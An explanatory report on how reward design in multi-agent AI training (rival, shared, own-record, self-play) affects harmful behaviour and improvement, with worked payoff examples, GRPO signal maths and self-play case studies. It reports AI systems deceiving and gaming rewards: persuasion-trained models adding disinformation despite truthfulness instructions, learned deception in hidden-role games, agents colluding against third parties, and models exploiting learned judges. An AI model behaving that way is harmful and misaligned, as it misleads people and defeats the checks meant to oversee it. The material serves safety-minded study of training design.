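# Cooperation and competition in multi-agent AI training: effects on harmful behaviour and on improvement

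## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Multi-agent training means training several AI systems together in a setting where each system's actions affect the others' results. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and they now apply it to language models. Designers can reward an agent for beating the others, for helping the group reach a good result, or for improving on its own past performance.

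Competition makes agents better at many tasks because each agent's improvement gives the others a harder problem to solve. It may also teach them to deceive, obstruct and exploit. One proposal for keeping the improvement without the harm is to let agents cooperate with one another and compete only with themselves. This proposal combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and some of its key words have two meanings.

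### Agents, policies and reward

An *agent* is an AI system that acts in an environment, such as a chessboard, a simulated warehouse or a conversation, and is trained on the results of its actions. At each step, the agent receives some information and picks an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

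Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The procedure doesn't check whether the designer would approve of an action, so if obstructing another agent reliably leads to high reward, training makes obstruction more common. The rules of chess determine the reward, but in open-ended work such as writing an essay, a *judge* decides how much reward an output earns. The judge may be a person, another model or a program.

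With a single agent in a fixed environment, the expected reward depends only on that agent's policy π, so we can write it J(π). With several agents, the expected reward of agent *i* depends on every agent's policy, so we write it J_i(π_1, π_2, …, π_n). Training can therefore raise an agent's reward by making that agent more skilled or, if another agent's failure increases the reward, by making it better at causing that failure, and the algorithm does not distinguish between the two.

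### Interests that agree, conflict, or do some of both

Game theorists classify situations by how the participants' interests align. In a *common-interest* setting, every agent ranks the outcomes identically, as when two robots carry a table and both succeed only if it arrives. Neither gains by harming the other, but they can still fail to coordinate. For example, cars can safely drive on either side of the road if they all use the same one, but two cars that have learned different sides will crash. In a *zero-sum* setting, such as two-player chess, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Cooperation is pointless because no outcome is better for both players than another.

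Most real situations fall in between. Two self-driving cars are each trying to arrive early, and both are trying to avoid a collision. This is a *mixed-motive* setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) defines such settings by the imperfect correlation between group members' incentives. The experiments gave agents different preferences over how outcomes are distributed across the group, a trait that social psychologists call social value orientation. Agents trained in populations with varied preferences developed more general and higher-performing policies than agents trained in populations with similar preferences. The set-up matters more here than the result, because it treats concern for others as something the designer can adjust.

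The setting the agents are in depends on both the task and how the designer rewards them. Two programs that sort parcels in the same warehouse have a common interest if the designer rewards both for the total sorted, and are in a zero-sum contest if the designer rewards only the one that sorts more. So it helps to distinguish an agent's *score*, meaning what it achieves in the task, from its reward, meaning what training increases. A reward rule turns scores into rewards.

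### Four reward rules and one example

Two agents have a joint task, and each can either work or obstruct. If both work, each scores 5. If one obstructs while the other works, the obstructor scores 4 and the worker scores 1. Obstructing a working partner therefore lowers the obstructor's score by one point and the partner's by four. If one agent works, which action will training favour in the other?

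| Reward rule | What the agent receives | If it works | If it obstructs | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own absolute score | its own score | 5 | 4 | working |
| Rival reward | its own score minus the other's | 0 | 3 | obstructing |
| Shared reward | the average of both scores | 5 | 2.5 | working |
| Own-record reward | its own score minus its earlier record, here 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | working |

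*Rival reward* is any reward that rises when another agent does worse. It can be based on a score difference, a win or a place in a ranking. All three favour a score of 4 against 1 over 5 against 5, since the first is a win and the second a draw. *Shared reward* depends wholly or partly on how the whole group does. *Own-record reward* rises when an agent does better than its own earlier results, with no opponent in the comparison.

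Only the rival rule favours obstruction, whatever the partner does. Against a partner that obstructs, an agent that works receives 1 − 4 = −3, while an agent that also obstructs receives 0 because the situation is symmetrical. So both agents learn to obstruct, and each receives 0, the same reward as if both had worked.

A partly rival reward can also favour obstruction. If the designer subtracts only a fraction *w* of the partner's score, then with these scores working gives a reward of 5 − 5*w* and obstructing gives 4 − *w*. Obstructing therefore gives the higher reward once *w* exceeds one quarter.

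*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examines training in which a designer rewards one agent, the adversary, for lowering the reward of another, the victim. The adversary may then act against its own incentive in the underlying game, which the paper calls *self-sabotage*. The obstructor does this on a small scale when it gives up one point to make its partner lose four. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, likewise defines sabotage by an agent's objective, not its policy, because the word implies intent and the intent lies in the objective. To avoid sabotage, *ROTATE* trains teammates that expose the learner's weaknesses but requires them to remain competent from every state they visit in training. A designer can apparently keep rivalry in training this way without also rewarding sabotage.

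The example favours the proposal, but a small change makes it less favourable. Suppose the obstructor scores 6 instead of 4, and both agents score 2 if both obstruct. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Obstructing now earns more than working under absolute score (6 against 5), even though that reward contains no rivalry. It also earns more under own-record reward (+1.5 against +0.5), because the record is fixed when the agent chooses, and subtracting the same number from both options cannot change which is larger. Of the four rules, only the shared average still favours working (5 against 3.5).

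An agent may therefore harm another either because the harm itself raises its reward or because the harm is a by-product of taking more for itself. Dropping rival reward deals with the first kind of harm. The second remains possible under any rule based only on the agent's own score, so a designer who worries about it needs shared reward too. A designer can do both by rewarding each agent for the group's average minus the group's previous average. In the altered example, working then earns +0.5 and obstructing earns −1.

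### Two ways of competing with oneself

"Competing with yourself" can describe two different arrangements. In *self-play*, an agent trains in a game whose other players are current or past copies of itself. In *own-record training*, the agent's score is compared only with its own past score, not with another player's. The term *self-directed competition* can cover both, as long as evidence about one isn't treated as evidence about the other.

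Self-play differs from trying to beat one's own past result because it involves an opponent who can be harmed. A runner trying to beat last month's time cannot interfere with last month's run. A chess program in self-play faces an opponent on every move, and its reward rises when that opponent loses. The incentive is the same when the opponent has the same network. Under a score-difference reward, obstructing a copy earns 3 and working with it earns 0. Self-play can therefore teach whatever tricks work against a rival.

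Perrault and Wilder (2026) explain in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that whether an agent might go easy on a copy of itself depends on why it cooperates. An agent that values its group's success for its own sake should keep cooperating with a copy even when their rewards are opposed, while one that cooperates because copies usually share its goals should stop once their interests diverge. The two agents would look alike in ordinary teamwork but behave differently in competitive self-play.

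Own-record reward has the opposite weakness. An agent trained alone gets no practice in harming others, but also none in dealing with them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a very capable system developed as if the world were a fixed source of feedback is unlikely to be cooperative. Once such a system is in use, the people and systems around it adapt to it, so its training no longer matches the world it acts in. This is a position paper, and it supports the claim with argument rather than measurement. The claim applies most directly to own-record training in isolation. A designer could also put several agents in one environment and reward each for beating its own past results, which would at least give them some contact with each other.

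Own-record reward is also easy to confuse with similar rewards. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a study of when language models should follow outside guidance, compared a plain reward for success with a reward for improving on what the same version of the model achieved without the guidance. Neither was consistently better. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the relative reward slightly strengthened the effects of the guidance, while absolute performance was lower or about the same in most conditions. Because the baseline was the current model's unguided performance rather than its past record, the study provides little evidence about whether rewarding an agent for beating its own record keeps it improving.

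### The argument in four premises

With these terms the proposal becomes an argument that someone could refute.

1. Agents learn to harm one another because rivalry pays for it.
2. Shared reward removes that payment.
3. Self-directed competition keeps enough improvement pressure, which is, roughly, how strongly training turns differences in performance into changes in the agents.
4. Cooperation brings no comparable harm of its own.

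If all four hold, a designer can remove rivalry between agents and lose little. The first two concern harm between agents, but the first cannot fully explain that harm, since agents in the prisoner's dilemma above harm one another simply for their own gain. A weaker version, that rivalry is a major cause of harm and that removing it helps, is easier to defend and still useful.

The third premise is where the double meaning does damage. The most impressive record of improvement through self-directed competition belongs to self-play in games such as Go, where an agent earns its reward by defeating an opponent. Anyone who cites that record in support of premise 3 has brought back the payment that premise 1 blames for the harm. Anyone who means own-record reward avoids the difficulty but can't borrow the evidence. (*Population-based training*, in which designers train many agents in parallel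 and replace the weak ones with altered copies of the strong, raises a similar problem, because agents that cooperate within a task may still compete to survive the selection.)

The fourth premise depends on who is inside the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when pricing programs in a market keep prices high. Collusion benefits the agents and harms someone outside the group, and a reward shared among the agents has no term for that harm. In the worked example, the average of 5 counts as the best outcome even if the actions that earn each agent 5 harm a third party.

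### Has anyone tested the first premise directly?

The test is to train two sets of agents in the same environment, identical except that one is rewarded for relative performance and the other for absolute performance, and count the harmful acts in each. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues asked whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more conflict-prone than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and listed this among questions that "remain largely unanswered". They thought it plausible, however, that selection on relative performance would favour traits such as vengefulness, dishonesty and spite.

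No one appears to have published that comparison for language models since, though several experiments are close to it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. This is good evidence that training for competitive success can produce deception, but it does not isolate rivalry as the cause. The models deceived their audience, and a seller rewarded for total sales, with no competitor, might have profited just as much from the same lies.

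In hidden-role games, a minority of players conceal who they are, so the deception is aimed more directly at rivals. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on such games by reinforcement learning. When the trained model played the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. According to the paper, this suggests that learned deception adapts to the opponent used in training, which is somewhat reassuring if it holds more widely. But the rules of these games call for deception, so the results can't show whether competition would lead models to deceive when they could be honest.

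Other studies examine finished models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put 25 models through 38 standard games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso attributes the spread to the developers' training pipelines. That seems likely, but pipelines differ in many ways, so a comparison of finished models cannot show that the reward rule is the cause. The design used in *neuralFOMO* (2025) could provide better evidence if it were applied before and after training. A model chooses among ways of splitting points with a peer, and in some versions the options with higher payoffs leave a smaller gap between the two. If the model is ahead and gives up points to preserve its lead, this suggests that it values relative standing.

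Comparing an agent's reward with another's does not always lead to conflict. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2019) studied simple agents playing a small repeated game, the Battle of the Exes. The agents coordinated better when the value of an agent's reward was reduced based on what the other received. The game is tiny and the finding may not generalise, but it means that premise 1 should refer to rewards for another agent's loss, not to every reward that depends on another agent's.

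A direct test would also have to establish why the agents behaved as they did, since cooperation learned for instrumental reasons may vanish when the incentives change. Perrault and Wilder propose separately varying the payoffs, the chances of later reciprocation and what a model knows about its partner. They tried this with current models in a simulated economy where each model had to earn credits to cover its upkeep, and concluded that different models cooperate through different mechanisms. They also found that rewording the task or the suggested role could change a model's behaviour dramatically. Researchers who compare relative and absolute reward using only one wording could therefore mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the reward.

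## What improvement pressure is and how it is measured

Testing the third premise requires a measure of *improvement pressure*, which is how strongly training turns differences in performance into changes in the agents.

Suppose an agent attempts a task several times and some attempts earn more reward than others. Improvement pressure is high if the next training step makes the better attempts much more likely, and zero if the step leaves the agent unchanged. It depends on how much the rewards differ and how strongly the training algorithm responds to those differences. A population of agents can also change through which agents survive and multiply, a process that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes mathematically.

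### Competition and difficulty are different things

Hammond and colleagues use the broader term *selection pressures* for the forces that determine which characteristics spread in a system and which disappear. They say the most prominent of these for today's most powerful AI systems is gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical values in small steps to improve its training score. Developers and users add pressure when they decide which models to keep, copy or ban.

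Hammond and colleagues also point out that competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt. Two finished chess programs can compete in a thousand tournament games, and neither will play any differently afterwards. Conversely, a single language model can improve a great deal without a rival by practising mathematics with an automatic checker. Improvement pressure doesn't require a rival, so the proposal is at least possible in principle.

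Improvement pressure depends on how well a task matches the agent's present ability, not on difficulty alone. A beginner who attempts only unsolved research problems will fail every time and learn nothing from trial and error, because no attempt is better than another. The same beginner learns just as little from sums they always get right.

### Learning from eight answers to one problem

The training of current language models makes this easy to calculate. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the workhorse of training on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an *advantage*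 for each answer:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1.

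If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight are wrong.

The share of groups that provide no training signal depends on the model's success rate *p* on the problem. If the attempts are independent, all eight are right with probability *p*⁸ and all eight are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the share is the sum of the two.

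| Success rate on the problem | Groups of eight that are all alike | Average standard deviation of a group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.03 |

The last column matters because Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the factor that sets the size of the update. If *k* of *G* answers are right, the update is

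√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G* × (average direction that favours the right answers − average direction that favours the wrong ones)

The first factor is the standard deviation. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all the answers agree. On average, it's about a quarter as large at a 95% success rate as at 50%. (The proof covers the basic update and sets aside refinements such as clipping, which limits how far one step can move the model.)

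The same answers with the same marks can also exert different pressure depending on the algorithm. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the size of the update proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A group with one right answer in eight produces an update about two-thirds as large as an evenly split group does with GRPO, but less than half as large with Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, using a single adjustable number for each problem in place of a language model. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 99%, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%.

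GRPO makes answers compete, because a right answer gets a larger advantage when more of the others are wrong. But the model writes each answer separately, so none can interfere with another. A relative score can therefore create pressure to improve without creating an opportunity for harm.

### Why the pressure fades

As a model masters a fixed set of problems, more of them move down the table. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of groups that gave the model nothing to learn from rose towards 100%. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports the same trend in a language model with 32 billion adjustable values. During training, the number of problems on which every answer was right kept growing.

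The loss can be large from the start. Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate from these records that 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of eight attempts. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%, partly because the model solved some problems every time and others never.

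Pressure from a fixed opponent fades in a similar way. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) considers games in which the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in skill. Once an agent is much stronger than its opponent, the curve is nearly flat, so a little more skill barely changes its chance of winning and provides almost no training signal. The slope is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of winning, and the spread of right-or-wrong marks depends on the same product.

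A designer can restore improvement pressure by giving the agent harder problems, an opponent that improves alongside it, or a pass mark that rises with its own results, as in ranked reward.

Tasks that are too hard cause the opposite problem. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that once the success rate falls below about 8.3%, all eight attempts in most groups of eight get the same result. They ran GRPO on five versions of a small coding model, which had previously trained for different lengths of time to imitate example solutions. The version with the most imitation training started with the highest success rate, 18.7% per attempt against 15.1% for the version with the least, but it did worst during GRPO. At its best, it solved 48% of problems at least once in ten attempts, while the version with the least imitation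 training reached 81%.

Aphale and Liu's explanation is that long imitation training had made the model's answers nearly identical. In the run they describe in detail, its success rate fell to 2% by step 200, so most groups of attempts contained only failures. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a separate evaluation with more attempts per problem found much smaller differences between the trained versions. In that evaluation all five versions did worse than before GRPO, though the one with the most imitation training still lost the most. A larger model that began far above the 8.3% threshold did not show this reversal. The result still suggests that a model's current score can be a poor guide to how much it can improve.

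### Strong pressure in the wrong direction

In Bay and Yearick's formula, the strength of the pressure depends only on how the marks are split, and its direction depends on which answers received the good marks. If a faulty checker marked every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right, *k* and *G* − *k* would swap, but the standard deviation would stay the same. Training would therefore push the model towards wrong answers exactly as hard as it would have pushed it towards right ones with a correct checker.

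Less extreme errors have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a judge can't recognise an invented citation and prefers answers that contain one, training will make invented citations more common. *DAPO* used a simple rule that compares the final answer with the correct one, because models often learn to exploit judges that are themselves trained networks. In El and Zou's election experiment, models that won more votes also spread more disinformation, so the pressure was effective but pushed towards something the designer didn't want.

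Rivalry can produce a stronger training signal for obstruction than absolute score produces for useful work. In the worked example of two agents with a joint task, obstructing earns three points more than working under rival reward, while working earns only one point more than obstructing under absolute score. An algorithm that responds to the raw size of a difference would learn to obstruct under rival reward faster than it would learn to work under absolute score. Evidence that competition creates strong pressure therefore does not by itself show that the pressure is useful.

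### How ratings and win rates mislead

Agents that play games often have no fixed test to pass, so researchers measure them against one another, usually with the *Elo rating* system also used in chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their match. On the usual scale, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%.

Only the differences between ratings matter. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that adding the same amount to every rating changes none of the predictions. A rating of 1,500 within a group of agents therefore does not show how good the group is.

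Elo also assumes that skill is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This isn't true in many games, such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first version of an agent favours rock, the second learns to favour paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each scores 64% against the version before it. If researchers rate each new version only by its matches against the previous one, the rating rises by 100 points each time. The fourth version is then rated 300 points above the first, even though it plays in exactly the same way. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of agents for Chinese chess, raises this problem and measures progress against whole populations instead.

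Matching every version against every other would expose the cycle in this example, but Elo's predictions can still depend on which agents are included. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found that adding near-copies of an agent can quickly make those predictions worse. This is a particular concern in self-play, where most of the population may be near-copies.

A change in training can also improve results on the training tasks while worsening them on new tasks, or the reverse. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained teams to play Capture the Flag on between 1 and 10,000 maps. They rated the teams separately on a map that all had trained on and on 100 maps that none had seen.

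| Maps used in training | Elo on a training map | Elo on unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Results on the training map understated progress here. A designer who looked only at them would stop at 100 maps and miss the further gains on unseen maps. The opposite error, in which ratings rise but general ability does not, is more worrying for the proposal. The rock-paper-scissors example shows how this can happen.

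An agent's win rate against an exact copy of itself doesn't measure its skill, because in a symmetrical game its expected score is 50% whether it is a beginner or a champion. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker. The method raised one model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, although that model had trained only on games. But a model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384, which on its own could suggest that learning had stalled.

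Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains elsewhere were smaller and levelled off, so ranking the two designs by win rate would have favoured the wrong one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

A win rate depends on the opponent, so it measures an agent's progress only if the opponent stays fixed. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that one agent won about 57% of its games against random play, about half against itself, and between 5% and 35% against a search program, depending on how much searching the program could do. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, saves versions of the agent at intervals and matches them all against the same pool of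 opponents. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* uses boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly and sets that program's rating to zero, so each agent's rating measures its distance from perfect play.

### Which measurements would show that pressure remains

The most direct evidence would be progress per unit of computation on *held-out tests*, meaning tasks or opponents that training never used. Counting training steps isn't enough, because some steps can take more computation than others. *DAPO* scored 50 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, against 47 for an earlier DeepSeek system, with half as many steps. But it also generates extra answers and discards every group in which all the answers score the same, so each step takes more computation. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, that kind of filtering required 3.5 times as many samples.

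It is unclear whether the filtering is worth the extra computing time. Adding it as the last of several changes raised *DAPO*'s score from 42 to 50. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it added over 25% to the computing time of each step and kept accuracy lower after about step 75. So a larger share of useful groups does not guarantee a better model.

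A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the computation used, is more informative than a final score. If the curve is still rising, the design still produces improvement. If it is flat, the pressure may have disappeared, the test may have become too easy, or the agent may be learning something the test doesn't measure.

The share of training samples that carry signal helps to separate these explanations. *SCOPE-RL* defines a version of this share as the fraction of problems whose group of answers do not all receive the same reward. When the curve is flat, a low share suggests that the pressure has faded, while a high share suggests that the pressure remains but in the wrong direction, or that the test can no longer detect gains.

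This share is easy to record and easy to inflate. Discarding uniform groups raises it to 100% among those that remain, so researchers should count every answer the model generated. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that such filtering recovers no signal from the hardest problems and concentrates training on medium-difficulty ones. Graded rewards cause another error because the measure counts any difference as signal. If a judge gives two answers 0.70 and 0.71, dividing by the standard deviation turns those scores into advantages of −1 and +1, even if the judge's preference was random. When a large team shares one reward, much of the variation in an agent's reward may come from its teammates' actions.

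*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers some evidence that lost signal hurts performance. Among saved versions of the models it studied, those that got every answer wrong on a larger share of problems also performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. But weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the missing signal made them worse. The direct test of the first premise compares reward rules and counts harmful acts. It could also test the third premise if researchers added a self-directed rule, gave each run the same computation and tracked each run's held-out scores.

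## Self-play: how a rival of equal strength drives improvement

By 1995, self-play had produced TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. These programs always had an opponent to beat, so their success can't show whether an agent would improve as much without one.

### The training loop

A basic self-play system repeats five steps.

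1. Two copies of the agent play many games against each other. The policy picks its moves with some randomness, so the games differ.
2. The rules of the game determine who won, so nobody has to judge the play. The winner might receive +1 and the loser −1.
3. The training algorithm makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely.
4. Every so often, the system stores a copy of the current policy.
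5. The system picks opponents for the next round, either the latest version of the agent or a sample of the stored ones.

An equal opponent keeps the training signal strong because the outcome stays uncertain, as it does with a problem the agent solves half the time. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the agent learns from the difference between its actual and expected results. If it wins with probability *P*, its expected result is 2*P* − 1. For an agent that wins 90% of its games, a win gives a difference of only +0.2. A loss gives −1.8, but losses are rare.

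The average size of the difference is 4*P*(1 − *P*). That is 1 for evenly matched players, 0.36 for an agent that wins 90% of its games, and 0.04 for one that wins 99%. In self-play the average stays near 1, because the opponent improves whenever the agent does.

Uncertainty about who will win isn't enough to drive improvement, however. Two players who bet on coin tosses are perfectly matched but have nothing to learn. Improvement can also stop if the game is too simple. Perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so an agent that has mastered the game learns no more from self-play than from a mathematics problem it always solves.

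### Why other learners supply new problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduced the term *autocurriculum* for what happens when self-play works. A curriculum in machine learning is a series of tasks that a designer arranges to help an agent learn. In an autocurriculum, a group of learners generates its own series of challenges as each learner adapts to changes in the others.

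Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent has nothing left to learn once it has found the best solution to its environment, so researchers have to keep building new environments, which is slow and expensive. They call this the "problem problem" and illustrate it with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on an empty board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

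A second player helps because each change in its strategy can change the best reply. An agent that was doing well then starts to lose, so ordinary training pushes it towards a new strategy without needing a separate reward for curiosity.

Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation can also generate autocurricula, because groups face new problems in organising their members. If they are right, a designer might be able to keep giving agents new problems without making them compete. But their most impressive example of continuing innovation is AlphaZero, which learned by competing against itself.

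### Simulated sumo

Two OpenAI projects gave early evidence that simple contests can teach complicated physical skills. In the earlier one, *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained agents with simulated bodies to compete in several games, including sumo wrestling. Each wrestler had either a human-like body or a four-legged one called an ant. A wrestler won by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received a reward of +1000 and the loser −1000, and both received −1000 for a draw.

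A body that moves at random almost never wins a wrestling match, so the agents first received rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving towards the centre of the ring. These rewards faded to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training, after which only the result of the match counted. The human-like wrestlers learned to hold a stable stance and to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged.

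Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept receiving the early rewards throughout training. Those agents mostly learned to stand up and move to the centre, and they lost to the agents whose early rewards had faded. The wrestling skills therefore came mainly from the contest rather than the hand-designed rewards.

The researchers then varied how old the opponents could be. They trained four versions of each wrestler, each with a different rule for sampling past opponents, and matched the four against one another.

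| Opponents used in training | Average win rate, human-like body | Average win rate, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of all versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Any version | 35% | 50% |

(The win rates do not average 50% because some matches were draws.) Training only against the latest version was worst for both bodies, even though the latest version is the closest match in skill. Very old opponents were also a poor choice for the human-like body, probably because the earliest versions could not stand up. Older opponents may not be better in every setting. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), agents in a different sumo simulation did about equally well whether they trained against the latest, the best or randomly chosen past versions. The choice mattered more in the board game Gomoku, where some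 match-ups between agents trained in these different ways ended about 57 to 43.

The sumo skills had some use outside the game. Bansal and colleagues put a wrestler without an opponent in a simulated wind and measured how long it stayed up. In the weakest wind, it lasted 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had trained alone to walk. In the strongest, it lasted 123 steps, compared with 95. This isn't a fair comparison of competitive and solitary training, because wrestling rewards an agent for resisting a push and walking does not. An agent that had trained alone to withstand pushes would have been a better comparison.

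### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider received +1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents were not rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

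The agents nevertheless went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter, which was possible because of a quirk in how the simulation handled movement.
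6. Hiders locked every box before building their shelter.

Each new strategy made the opposing team's previous strategy less effective, as the idea of an autocurriculum predicts. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. But fewer stages appeared when the environment had less random variation, and training runs that used too few games per update never reached the fourth stage. The researchers also thought that this environment was unlikely to produce a seventh stage.

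The study also compared hide-and-seek with learning that needs no rival, in which some agents were rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely visited before. When the researchers judged novelty only by the positions of the boxes, these agents moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When the researchers also included details such as each box's rotation and speed, the agents did much less. The hide-and-seek agents didn't need a person to specify which details were interesting. This is evidence for rivalry as a source of useful behaviour, but only in comparison with the rival-free methods that the study tried.

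It is less clear that hide-and-seek made the agents generally more capable. The researchers trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world. On three tasks, they learned faster and reached slightly higher final scores than agents without that experience. On another, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although building shelters was one of the main things hiders had learned to do. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

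In two of the six stages, one team locked away objects that the other team could use. This is harmless in a game whose rules allow it, but it means that the same reward pushed agents both to improve and to obstruct their opponents.

### SPIRAL: self-play with language models

SPIRAL, the self-play system that Liu and colleagues built for language models, is a more relevant test for current AI than physical skills in a simulator, which are a long way from general reasoning. Its games were tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. One network played both sides, with an instruction specifying which side it was on. Each run lasted 400 training steps.

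SPIRAL uses one network for both sides of a game, even when one side has an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe. A win from the favoured side is weaker evidence of skill, so SPIRAL subtracts from each result a running average of the results for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing during training, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

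The eight reasoning tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. To test whether exposure to the games alone would have the same effect, the researchers also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
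| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play had the highest average for all five models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, however, imitation alone produced more than half of the gain (5.7 of 10.5 points). Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the same model to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

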